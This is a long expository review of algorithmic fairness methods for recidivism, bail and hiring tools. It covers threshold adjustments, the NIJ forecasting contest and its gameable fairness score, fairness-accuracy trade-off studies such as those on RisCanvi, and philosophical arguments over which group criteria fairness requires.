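The penalties for false positives have to balance across the groups. In the two-group table, Group A has 500 non-reoffenders and Group B has 700. If the penalty for wrongly flagging someone rises from 1 to 1.35 in Group A, it falls from 1 to 0.75 in Group B, because 500 × 0.35 = 700 × 0.25. Training then puts more weight on avoiding false positives in Group A than in Group B. If group membership is not an input, the model can do this only by giving less weight to facts that are more common in Group A, such as a long arrest record. With only two groups, a developer can also try a range of penalties and keep the best single model, which avoids the random choice in the last step.

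The method can enforce equal selection rates or equal error rates, but not calibration or equal positive predictive value. Those two criteria compare people who receive the same score or flag, and changing the model changes which people receive it.

A model that meets a fairness limit on its training data may still exceed it on new people. The uncertainty typically shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so a group with a hundredth as many people needs about ten times the tolerance. In *Learning a fair loss function in pytorch*, Wheeler added a fairness penalty to a model's training and found that false positive rates in the test data differed by race about as much as they did without the penalty.

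Developers also have to decide what kind of error to minimize within the fairness limit. Wu and colleagues suggest assigning weights to false positives and false negatives, then minimizing the weighted total while keeping the groups' false negative rates within a small tolerance of each other. To set these weights, an agency has to state how many people it would wrongly flag to catch one more reoffender.

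### Adjusting the output

A court or employer usually cannot retrain a tool it buys, but it can change how it uses the results. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) showed how to do this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, using only the tool's output, each person's group, and past data on outcomes.

The simplest adjustment is a separate threshold for each group. A developer can generally choose thresholds that equalize either the false positive rates or the false negative rates across groups. Equal opportunity requires only one of these rates to be equal. Equalizing both is harder because each group has only one threshold to adjust but two rates to match.

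Hardt and colleagues equalize error rates across groups by randomizing some decisions. Each group gets a lower and an upper threshold. The tool flags everyone above the upper threshold, nobody below the lower one, and people in between with a fixed probability. Adjusting that probability can give a group any error rates between those the two thresholds would produce on their own. From the pairs of false positive and false negative rates that both groups can reach, the developer picks the one with the lowest expected loss.

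If the tool reports flags but no scores, the developer instead chooses four probabilities, two for each group. One is the chance of a final flag for people the tool flagged, and the other is the chance for people it did not flag. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the best four. The table below shows two such rules applied to the two-group example.

| Rule | False positive rate, A / B | False negative rate, A / B | Total errors |
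|---|---|---|---|
| Original flags | 0.40 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 640 |
| Cancel 57% of Group A's flags at random | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.40 | 697 |
| Leave Group A alone and randomize in Group B | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 | 800 |

The second rule equalizes false positive rates by cancelling some of Group A's flags at random. A correct flag is as likely to be cancelled as a wrong one, so the tool fails to flag many more of the people in Group A who reoffend.

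The third rule equalizes both error rates by making the tool worse for Group B. It cancels 21 percent of Group B's flags at random and flags a random 32 percent of the people the tool had cleared. Of the 224 people flagged this way, about 186 would not have reoffended. The rule makes 800 errors in total, the same number as if the tool had flagged nobody. No rule that starts from these flags and equalizes both error rates makes fewer errors.

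Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this because it gives whoever uses the tool a reason to collect better data on the group the tool predicts worst. The shared error rates can be no better than the tool can manage for that group. The argument is strongest for a lender, who loses money on every mistaken refusal. It is weaker for a court, because the people flagged at random bear most of the harm. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies other cases in which a fairness constraint leaves some subgroups significantly worse off.

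Raising the score threshold reduces false positives while adding fewer false negatives than cancelling flags at random, because it removes the flags of the lowest-scoring people first. Raising PATTERN's threshold from 40 to 55 points, for example, cut the false positive rate to 0.10 and raised the false negative rate to 0.61. Cancelling flags at random to reach the same false positive rate would have raised the false negative rate to about 0.76.

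These adjustments also don't account for why the groups' scores differ. Hardt and colleagues describe two lending scores. One draws on a stand-in for group membership, such as the language spoken at home, and the other uses only income, which directly affects repayment. They show that the data on scores, groups and outcomes can be identical for both, so the method would correct them in the same way, although many people would object only to the first.

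### When the tool needs to know a person's group

All of these methods use data on group membership, or an estimate of it, during development. Some also need it for each new person the finished tool assesses.

| Method | During development | For each new person |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing or relabeling | Yes | No |
| Subtracting group averages from inputs | Yes, or an estimate | Yes, or an estimate |
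| Reductions method | Yes | No |
| Group thresholds or randomized flags | Yes | Yes |

An employer that does not ask applicants their race cannot apply a separate threshold by race, and discrimination law may forbid an employer that does ask from doing so. The reductions method avoids the first problem. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, however, adjusting the output removed gaps more dependably, leaving only gaps too small to distinguish from chance.

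### Ranked lists and candidate searches

Many hiring screens produce a ranked list, which a recruiter reads from the top. Equal selection rates among the first 100 names mean little if the recruiter stops at 20 and most of the women are ranked lower, so a fairness constraint has to apply at several points in the list. An employer might require at least two women in the first five places and four in the first ten. The software fills each place with the highest-scoring remaining candidate, or with the highest-scoring remaining woman if choosing a man would make the requirement impossible to meet. Candidates of the same sex stay in order of score.

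Some employers interview candidates one at a time and stop when they find someone good enough. Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh (2025), in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints*, add fairness constraints to a classic model of this kind of search. The employer has a rough idea of what each candidate might be worth, pays to interview a candidate and learn the true value v, and can hire only people it has interviewed. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the best strategy gives each candidate an index σ that satisfies

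E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c,

where c is the cost of the interview and E means the average over the candidate's possible values. The employer interviews people in order of their index and stops when the best person so far is worth more than the highest index remaining.

Suppose an interview costs $1,000. One candidate is certain to be worth $5,000 to the employer. Another has a 20 percent chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Their indices are $4,000 and $5,000, so the employer should interview the riskier candidate first. If the interview goes badly, the safer candidate is still available.

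Aminian and colleagues prove that the best strategy still uses indices when the employer wants to hire equal numbers of men and women on average. The employer adds a fixed amount to the value of every candidate in one group, subtracts the same amount in the other, and searches as before. This produces ties, which the employer breaks with one of two rules, chosen at random with odds that make the averages equal. Every index in a group moves by the same amount, so the order within each group stays the same.

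If the employer instead wants equal numbers of interviews, the best strategy adjusts the interview costs, which can change the order of candidates within a group. In the example, raising the cost to $1,500 lowers the safer candidate's index to $3,500 and the riskier candidate's to $2,500, so the safer candidate now comes first.

These constraints hold only on average over many searches, so a single search may still end with only men hired. Aminian and colleagues also define parity as equal numbers of hires, which differs from equal selection rates when the groups differ in size. If 100 men and 50 women apply, hiring equal numbers would mean hiring women at twice the rate of men. A quota, which sets a minimum share of hires for one group, can instead match that group's share of applicants.

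Strict parity can also leave jobs empty. In simulations, Aminian and colleagues gave two groups the same distribution of true ability but made one group look worse in interviews. When this bias was moderate, parity did the employer little harm. When it was severe, the employer sometimes left positions unfilled to keep the numbers equal. A quota with a carefully chosen minimum avoided this problem. The constraint also often benefited the simulated employer in the long run, because it partly corrected for the misleading interviews. That benefit depends on the assumption that the groups are equally able.

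### A forecasting contest with a fairness penalty

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, ran a public contest to predict reoffending with a fairness measure built into some of the prizes. The data covered more than 25,000 people whom Georgia released from prison to parole between 2013 and 2015. Contestants trained models on about 18,000 of them and predicted the chance that each of the other 7,807 would be arrested for a new crime in the first, second and third years. For the fairness prizes, the institute scored each entry as

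(1 − mean squared error) × (1 − |FPR<sub>Black</sub> − FPR<sub>white</sub>|),

where FPR is the false positive rate and a forecast of 0.5 or more counted as a prediction of rearrest. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, explain that the institute chose false positives because people wrongly labeled high risk can face excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes.

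The table compares the winning fairness scores published by the National Institute of Justice with the score the most accurate entry would have received with no racial gap.

| | Men: winner | Men: most accurate entry, no gap | Women: winner | Women: most accurate entry, no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.845 | 0.846 |
| Year 2 | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| Year 3 | 0.851 | 0.854 | 0.885 | 0.886 |

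Wheeler (2021), in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge*, points out that these fairness scores are the combined scores, for which higher is better. The official results mislabel them "Brier Score", another name for mean squared error, for which lower is better.

The scores were so close that a tiny gap between false positive rates could keep a team from winning a prize. CrimeFree had the most accurate first-year forecasts for men but did not make the top five for fairness, so its false positive rates must have differed by at least 0.4 percentage points.

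Contestants could easily avoid the penalty by lowering every forecast of 0.5 or more to 0.4999. The model would then predict no rearrests, so both false positive rates would be zero and there would be no gap to penalize. Accuracy would fall only slightly. Only 29.8 percent of the people in the training data were rearrested in the first year, so few forecasts reached 0.5 and most would not change. If someone's true chance of rearrest is 0.6, lowering the forecast from 0.6 to 0.4999 adds only about 0.01 to that person's expected squared error.

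Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, compared capping every forecast just below 0.5 with more serious methods. They trained models on half of the contest's training data and tested them on the other half. One method gave Black and white parolees equal total weight, and another penalized differences in the average scores of people who were not rearrested. A third subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of Black parolees at or above 0.5, but never lowered a score below 0.4999. All the models had about the same mean squared error, 0.192 or 0.193, and their fairness scores ranged from 0.787 to 0.808. Capping did as well as the other methods or better. Mohler and Porter acknowledge that the result is useless in practice, because a parole agency needs to know who is at high risk.

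Capping forecasts also worked in the contest. Mohler and Porter's team, PASDA, capped its forecasts for women and placed first, third and second in the three years. It did not cap its forecasts for men and never made the top five. Another prize-winning team, MCHawks, did something similar. One of its two members writes in Wheeler's *New paper* that they had adjusted their results "to say no one was high risk". Wheeler's *Variance of leaderboard metrics for competitions* estimates that this added only 0.001 to 0.002 to their mean squared error.

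Eleven of the 15 winning entries for women had no penalty, compared with 4 of 15 for men. White and colleagues attribute the difference to women's lower rearrest rates, which kept more of their forecasts below 0.5. They also found that a model giving the same forecast to everyone of the same sex, race and age would have had no penalty, because none of its forecasts reached 0.5.

The National Institute of Justice noted in its summary of the contest that winners had much smaller penalties than other entrants, and suggested that fairness had improved along with accuracy. The smaller penalties are weak evidence of improved fairness, because the penalty helped determine who won. *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) found that the winning teams wrote little about fairness in their reports, partly because the institute had not required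 them to discuss it. It also concluded that the differences between winning scores were too small to matter in practice.

A different formula would not necessarily have solved the problem. Wheeler prefers to add a fairness penalty to the error instead of multiplying the two, but a model that flags nobody would still receive no penalty. It would also pass a test of false negative rates, since it misses every reoffender in both groups, and a test of selection rates, since it selects nobody. With a threshold closer to the base rate, capping would increase the error more, because more forecasts would have to change. The institute could also have required every entry to flag the same number of people, such as the number that Georgia's parole officers could supervise closely.

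## What a fairness constraint costs

A developer who imposes a fairness constraint has fewer models to choose from. The best model that meets the constraint can match the best model overall but never outperform it, because a developer without the constraint could have chosen the same model. This holds only for the objective the developer set and the data used to measure it, and it doesn't establish how much worse the constrained model performs, if at all.

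### One threshold or several

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the argument for bail. Suppose a court counts each violent crime prevented as a gain of 1 and each detention as a cost c. If c is 0.2, detaining five people is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one violent crime. The value of a rule is then

E[D × (R − c)],

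where D is 1 for defendants the rule detains and 0 for the rest, R is a defendant's chance of committing a violent crime if released, and E means the average over all defendants. Detaining someone raises this total if R is above c and lowers it if R is below. The best rule therefore uses c as the threshold for everyone, whatever their race.

A fairness constraint generally requires a different risk threshold for each group. If the court must detain equal shares of two groups, the best rule is to detain the riskiest people in each group until it reaches that share. Equal false positive rates also lead to group thresholds. Any other rule that meets this constraint detains some people while releasing riskier members of the same group. The court could detain those riskier people instead, and because they are less likely to be false positives, it could detain more people at the same false positive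 rate and prevent more crime.

Suppose the thresholds are 20 percent for Black defendants and 10 percent for white defendants. The court releases a Black defendant with a 19 percent risk and detains a white defendant with an 11 percent risk. Swapping the two decisions would prevent 0.08 violent crimes on average without detaining anyone extra. Moving the thresholds further apart affects more defendants and leads to more violent crimes, on average, for each defendant affected. If defendants are spread evenly across the risks near the threshold, halving the distance between the thresholds cuts the number of additional violent crimes to about a quarter.

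Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how fairness constraints would affect violent crime in Broward County if the court detained 30 percent of defendants. Compared with a single risk threshold, requiring equal detention rates raised violent crime by released defendants an estimated 9 percent, and requiring equal false positive rates raised it 7 percent. Requiring equal detention rates only among people with similar criminal records raised it 4 percent. A single threshold would have released between 10 and 17 percent of the people detained under these constraints. The estimates assume exact equality, which raises crime more than approximate equality would, and they use arrests to measure crime.

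### Smaller costs in later studies

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found that fairness constraints caused almost no loss of accuracy in four settings where a program cannot help everyone who needs it. The settings were mental health outreach to people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County, Kansas; safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose; support for students who might drop out in El Salvador; and a hypothetical program to help teachers whose classroom funding requests might fail.

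Researchers gave each group its own threshold so that a program would reach the same share of people in need in every group, without changing the total number of places. They chose the thresholds on earlier data and tested them on later data. Before the adjustment, the share of people in need whom the Kansas models identified was 50 percent larger among white people than among nonwhite people, and the disparity in El Salvador was larger. The adjustment greatly reduced the disparities, while the share of places that went to people with the predicted outcome changed by no more than one percentage point in any program, which in Kansas is 5 of the 500 people selected.

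This is good evidence that large disparities can be fixed with little loss when the people on either side of a threshold have similar risks. It is weaker evidence about bail, where a mistaken detention puts someone in jail rather than wasting a place in a program.

On the COMPAS data, Lin and Booth found that partly closing the racial gap modestly lowered performance. The gap is the larger of the differences in false positive and false negative rates. The table gives averages over five random splits of the data.

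| Model | Accuracy | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.681 | 0.242 |
| Constrained, using recorded race | 0.674 | 0.154 |
| Lin and Booth's method, using estimated groups | 0.678 | 0.130 |

The second model makes about 7 more mistakes per 1,000 people than the first. The third makes about 3 more, a difference smaller than the variation between splits. But both still leave a gap of at least 13 percentage points.

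Lin and Booth also show when the cost grows. Their method subtracts group averages from the inputs, which removes useful information if the best predictors differ a lot between groups. With a single input and two groups, the share of its predictive power that survives is

σ² / (σ² + q(1 − q)μ²),

where μ is the difference between the group averages, σ² is the variance within each group, and q is one group's share of the population. If the groups are the same size and their averages differ by one standard deviation, 80 percent survives. If they differ by three, only 31 percent does. In one simulation where the strongest predictor was closely tied to group, increasing the fairness penalty raised the error rate from about 10 to 30 percent. When the strongest predictor was unrelated to group, the error rate stayed between about 18 and 25 percent.

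### Accuracy on a biased label

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* objects that studies of this kind measure accuracy by rearrest instead of reoffending. If arrests overstate the risk of Black defendants, a constraint could make a model worse at predicting rearrest but better at predicting reoffending. The article argues that a constraint does not reduce public safety as long as it corrects for no more than the bias in arrests.

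The article tests the effect of constraints by comparing constrained and unconstrained models from a range trained with the reductions method. The table restates its results for 1,244 people, 441 of whom were rearrested. Each constraint has its own unconstrained comparison.

| Model | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Rearrested but not flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 300 | 90 | 231 | 74.2% |
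| Equal selection rates | 23 | 3 | 421 | 65.9% |
| Unconstrained | 431 | 141 | 151 | 76.5% |
| Equal error rates | 219 | 39 | 261 | 75.9% |

The model with equal selection rates flags almost nobody, much like the capped forecasts in the National Institute of Justice contest. It misses 95 percent of the people who were rearrested, and its accuracy is barely better than the 64.5 percent from flagging no one.

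The second constraint adds only eight errors overall, with 110 more missed rearrests and 102 fewer wrong flags. But the model also flags only half as many people, as it would with a higher threshold. It still misses rearrests at different rates, 51 percent for Black people and 72 percent for others, a gap of 21 points compared with 26 before. A better test would keep the number of flags fixed, as Rodolfa and colleagues did with the number of places in their programs.

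Some of the missed rearrests may not matter if bias led to arrests that were mistaken or were for conduct that a bail court has little reason to prevent, such as drug possession. But if police simply catch a larger share of Black offenders, each missed rearrest is still a missed offense. The remedy would then be to flag more people in the other group, whereas these models flag fewer in both. For violent crime, the data that Fogliato and colleagues collected suggest that arrests do not overstate Black offending. The article acknowledges that a constraint could overcorrect, and it has no direct record of offending to check against. Its argument shows that predicting rearrest less accurately does not necessarily harm society, but its experiments do not rule out harm.

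The argument is stronger when the label is a past human decision. The article describes an earlier study of a model trained on mortgage lenders' approvals. A constraint cut the racial gap in approval rates from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points and raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and 15 points for Black applicants. Accuracy here means agreement with the lenders, so some of the loss may come from the model no longer copying their prejudice. The same would apply to a hiring screen trained on recruiters' past choices.

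### Searching among near-equal models

Even when the label is sound, the cost can be small because many models are often almost as accurate as the best one. Outcomes such as reoffending are hard to predict, and the inputs overlap. A developer might move points from prior arrests to age at first arrest and make about as many mistakes, but about different people. The set of near-equal models contains every model h for which

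error(h) ≤ error(best model) + ε,

where ε is the loss of accuracy the developer will accept. Researchers call it a Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A less discriminatory model is one in this set that produces smaller differences between groups.

For simple models, such as short decision trees, a computer can sometimes list the whole set. For others, developers can sample from the set or use an optimization program to find the model with the smallest gap. Training a few models and keeping the fairest may not be enough. In an initial test in Kansas, every model that Rodolfa and colleagues trained had a significant disparity until they adjusted its thresholds.

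In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) ran such a search for RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 facts about a prisoner. Of these, 20 are fixed, such as age at the start of criminal activity, and 23 can change, such as education. Its low, medium or high rating informs decisions about parole, prison conditions and rehabilitation. An outside audit had found that it missed many reoffenders and that its false positive rates differed between nationals and foreigners.

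RisCanvi's outcome label records whether a person returns to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Labeling cases by hand is slow, partly because people sometimes return for crimes they committed before their first term, and those returns do not count. Singh and Castillo wrote a program to apply the legal rules, and researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples until its labels matched their own. The resulting dataset covers 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019 and is 17 times as large as the one behind the current tool.

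The test data contained the 1,881 releases in 2019, of which 29 percent ended in reoffending. The training data contained all 8,177 releases from 2010 to 2014, plus 1,958 people released between 2015 and 2018 who had reoffended. It left out everyone else released in those four years, because nobody could yet have known whether they would go five years without reoffending. As a result, about 55 percent of the training cases were reoffenders, nearly twice the share in the test data.

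The search had two steps. The first looked for a scoring system with whole-number points that minimized the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Singh and Castillo allowed no negative points, so that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. The second step searched systems with nearly the same error for the one that minimized

max(largest gap in false positive rates, largest gap in false negative rates),

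where each gap is between the highest and lowest rates among groups defined by age, sex and nationality. The solver did not prove that it had found the best answer to either problem, although its results had largely stopped improving before time ran out.

The table gives results for the 2019 releases, in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of reoffenders flagged and the share of non-reoffenders not flagged, so flagging nobody would score 50.

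| Model | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap, false positives | Largest gap, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 55.3 | 5.2 | 84.3 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Boosted trees, a more complex method | 70.7 | 46.6 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 5.4 |
| Points system before the fairness search | 70.0 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| Lowest-risk policy | 70.6 | 27.8 | 31.1 | 0.5 | 5.9 |

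When the fairness search was allowed one percentage point more error in training, it brought the largest gap in the test down to about 5 points. But the points system from the first step already had gaps of only 2.5 and 5.9 points in the test, even though its largest gap in training was 30 points. The study therefore shows that a fair model can be about as accurate as a complex one, but it provides little evidence of how much accuracy is lost by removing a large gap. Most of the improvement over RisCanvi came before the fairness search, from models trained on the new data. These models also flagged about 55 percent of the 2019 releases, compared with RisCanvi's 8 percent.

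### When the choice of model decides the rating

Many near-equal models make it easier to find a fair one, but they also mean a prisoner's rating can depend on which model officials happen to choose. Singh and Castillo examined 78 models from their search, all with similar accuracy and similar gaps. On average, two models picked at random gave 91 percent of people the same rating. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 percent of people. The other 30 percent or so, mostly people close to the threshold, could have received either rating.

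The models could have disagreed much more often. If r of K models misclassify a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Suppose each of the 78 models is wrong about 35 percent of people, roughly the error rate of the points system. If the errors were spread as evenly as possible across people, 27 or 28 models would misclassify each person, and two random models would agree only 54 percent of the time. Actual agreement was higher because the models tended to misclassify the same people, even though they assigned quite different points to the same facts.

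Officials could average the models, but the resulting score would be harder to explain. They could also pick a model at random for each prisoner, but people tend to dislike this. Singh and Castillo instead propose a lowest-risk policy, which flags a person only if all 78 models do. They base it on the legal principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Among people released in 2019, it would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer than the original points system did and missed about 77 more reoffenders. It had the highest balanced accuracy of the policies they compared.

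Part of that success probably comes from the training data, which contained too many reoffenders. This made the models flag too many people, and requiring all 78 to agree offset the error. A single model with a higher threshold might do much the same. The policy is also still somewhat arbitrary, because someone has to decide which models to include, and adding a model can only remove flags. Even with 91 percent agreement, another model that performs about as well might still reverse a particular prisoner's rating.

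Singh and Castillo recommend the policy for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the person rated. It would be harder to apply in hiring, because an employer with 20 interview slots cannot give every applicant the benefit of the doubt.

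## Arguments over which inequality is unfair

Whether a constraint is worth its drawbacks depends partly on whether the inequality it removes was unfair. Some complaints of unfairness are comparative, such as that a tool treats Black defendants worse than white ones. Others object to treatment nobody should receive, such as a court jailing someone for a crime that has not happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds, but the group criteria address only comparative complaints.

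### Equal risk for people who would not reoffend

The simplest argument for equal error rates starts from ProPublica's finding about defendants who were not arrested again. These Black and white defendants were alike in the way that mattered, yet they faced different risks of wrongful detention. Elzayn and Goldin call the underlying principle horizontal equity, which requires decision makers to treat people with the same outcome alike, whatever their group.

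One premise in these arguments is that people are alike if their outcomes are alike. At a bail hearing, nobody knows the defendants' outcomes yet, so a judge can only compare them on the evidence. A defender of the premise can answer that jurors don't know who is innocent either, and most people would still object if innocent members of one group were twice as likely to be convicted.

The argument also assumes that a group's false positive rate measures the risk its members run, but the rate is only an average. A Black defendant with a clean record may be less likely to be wrongly flagged than a white defendant with ten past arrests. The philosophers Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil hold that everyone should face an equal risk of mistaken conviction, which would rule out differences in risk within groups too. Hellman discusses their view in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) but objects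 only to disparities between protected groups.

Hellman, a law professor, begins by distinguishing deciding what to believe from deciding what to do. A doctor may think a baby is very unlikely to have caught rabies from a bat in the house but still recommend shots because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil suit but vote to acquit in a criminal trial. Equal positive predictive value means that a flag is equally good evidence about members of each group. This helps a judge decide what to believe, but what the judge should do also depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

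The ratio of false positives to false negatives can express a judgment about which error is worse. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, whereas airport screeners accept many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. If juries convicted white defendants only when guilt was beyond reasonable doubt, but Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, they would plainly treat the races differently. Hellman argues that applying a different error ratio to each race would be wrong in the same way. Dividing COMPAS's false positive rate by its false negative rate gives about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

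Those figures do not prove that COMPAS applied two standards, as Hellman concedes, because the ratio also depends on who is being judged. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court would release nearly all of them. Its ratio of errors would differ greatly from the ratio for people arrested on strong evidence, even though it applied the same standard of proof. Hellman therefore treats a gap in the ratios as grounds for suspicion, which gives an agency a reason to spend money checking its data for bias.

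Accurate data may reflect an earlier wrong. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board counts the abuse against them. The board's prediction may be correct, but its decision harms them further because of something done to them. Hellman calls this "compounding injustice".

This is a modest defense of ProPublica's complaint, and the ratio of the two error rates is a loose test of equal risk. If both rates were 40 percent in one group and 10 percent in another, the ratio would be 1 in each group, but a person who would not reoffend would be four times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

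### One threshold and unequal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel reject equal error rates altogether. They argue that fairness means holding everyone to the same standard of risk, and that error rates differ under that standard whenever the groups contain different mixes of risk. This would happen even if, for example, every risk estimate were exactly right and a tool flagged everyone above 50 percent.

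| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60 percent risk, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People with a 20 percent risk, none flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffend, among flagged | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 200/600 = 0.33 | 80/720 = 0.11 |
| False negative rate | 100/400 = 0.25 | 160/280 = 0.57 |

In this example, two people with the same risk always get the same decision, yet the false positive rate is three times as high in Group A. Discrimination would show up near the threshold, if the tool flagged members of one group at a lower risk than members of the other. Error rates also count people far from the threshold, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

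A group's false positive rate can fall while the group is treated worse. Suppose prosecutors begin charging people in Group A with minor drug offenses, which brings in 1,500 more people, each with a 20 percent risk of reoffending. The tool flags none of them. These added charges raise the number of people in Group A who do not reoffend from 600 to 1,800, so the group's false positive rate drops to 200/1,800, or 0.11, the same as Group B's.

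Worse predictions can have the same effect. Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted a model to the Broward County data and compared randomly chosen pairs of defendants of the same race, one rearrested for violence and one not. The rearrested defendant had the higher risk score in 76 percent of Black pairs and 75 percent of white pairs. The information about Black defendants was no poorer, but their false positive rate was much higher. When the researchers blurred the scores of Black defendants by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together, the false positive rates became equal only once the figure for Black pairs had fallen from 76 to 57 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. This weakens the claim by Hardt and colleagues that requiring equal error rates pushes developers to collect better data.

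Corbett-Davies and Goel add that equalizing the rates can harm both groups. If the best single threshold is 25 percent, the best way to equalize false positive rates in Broward County would be to set thresholds of about 31 percent for Black defendants and 17 percent for white defendants. (The paper's text reverses these figures, but its argument requires this order.) Courts would then detain some white defendants below the original threshold and release some Black defendants above it. If most violence stays within a community, Black residents would bear most of the resulting crime. That premise is questionable, because in federal figures that Hellman cites, only about half of violent victimizations from 2012 to 2015 involved a victim and an offender of the same race.

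The case for one threshold also assumes that mistakes are equally harmful for everyone and that the risk estimates are accurate. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that either assumption can be wrong. If detaining a Black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white one, different thresholds may be right. If arrests overstate one group's risk, a single score threshold means detaining members of that group at a lower actual risk than other defendants.

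Infra-marginality explains why unequal error rates alone are weak evidence of a double standard, but it does not justify every gap. PATTERN, for example, had a lower positive predictive value for Black men than for white men, even though Black men had a higher base rate. If one threshold were applied to equally good risk estimates, a higher base rate would usually raise predictive value. This gap suggests that the same score may have meant a lower risk for Black men, though a different spread of risks within each group could also produce it.

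### Coins in two rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness requires almost none of the group criteria. In his thought experiment, each person is randomly assigned to one of two rooms and given a random coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

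| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.60, 10 at 0.40 |
| Land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 3/10 | 4/10 |
| False negative rate | 1/10 | 4/10 |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 0.75 | 6/10 = 0.60 |
| All errors | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Average score, heads / tails | 0.69 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.48 |

The algorithm fails equal selection rates, equal error rates, equal positive predictive value and Thorndike's ratio, even though the base rates are equal and the impossibility theorems don't apply. It is calibrated within each room because every score is the coin's true chance. Hedden argues that the algorithm is perfectly fair to people in both rooms, and that a perfectly fair algorithm cannot violate a necessary condition of fairness. He concludes that none of the criteria it violates is necessary, which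 rules out all but calibration of the eleven he considers.

Hedden argues that prizes and penalties could follow from the algorithm's predictions without anyone being treated differently because of their room. He is replying to the possible objection that the algorithm is fair only because its predictions have no consequences. The same reply is available if chance plays no part in the outcome. If the people scored by any well-calibrated predictor of reoffending were split at random between two rooms, error rates might differ between the rooms, but not because the predictor was unfair to either.

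Most replies to Hedden rely on the difference between race and the rooms in his counterexample. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, shapes people's lives and has been a basis of oppression, but argues that one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarizes a reply, written with three colleagues, which argues that different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes that coin, whereas a risk score describes how often other people with similar records were rearrested, so a person's treatment depends on what others did and how officials recorded it. A criterion could be unnecessary for predictions about coins and still be necessary for risk scores.

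In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) also think that predictions can be unjust in themselves. They place themselves between "minimalists", who want engineers to attend only to a model's performance, and "maximalists", who want them to build just societies. According to MINT Lab's summary, *'On the Site of Predictive Justice' published in Nous*, they hold that worse performance for a systematically disadvantaged group can be grounds for criticizing a model, whatever its downstream effects. The coin algorithm makes twice as many errors in Room B, but the people there aren't systematically disadvantaged, so the example can't refute a requirement that applies only to disadvantaged groups.

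Another reply, proposed by the philosopher Fabian Beigang, is to require equal error rates only after matching members of the two groups on the features relevant to the prediction. The coin algorithm would pass this test, because people whose coins have the same label face the same chances of error in either room. In court, though, someone must decide which features to match on, and matching on arrest records would hide the effect of uneven policing.

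Hedden's example does not rule out one further criterion, base rate tracking, which requires the gap between the groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, the philosopher Benjamin Eva added this criterion in 2022, arguing that the weaker form of calibration, in which outcome rates need not equal the scores, is not enough for fairness.

Suppose a tool gives scores of 0.90 and 0.10, but in both groups people with those scores reoffend at rates of 50 and 30 percent. If 80 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B get the high score, the base rates are 46 and 34 percent, while the average scores are 0.74 and 0.26. The tool is weakly calibrated, but the gap between the groups' average scores is four times the gap between their base rates. The coin algorithm passes Eva's test, with an average score of 0.50 in both rooms.

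*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that even base rate tracking, which is weaker than strict calibration, conflicts with equal error rates unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Eva's *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* also finds that base rate tracking is closely related to Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should get similar treatment.

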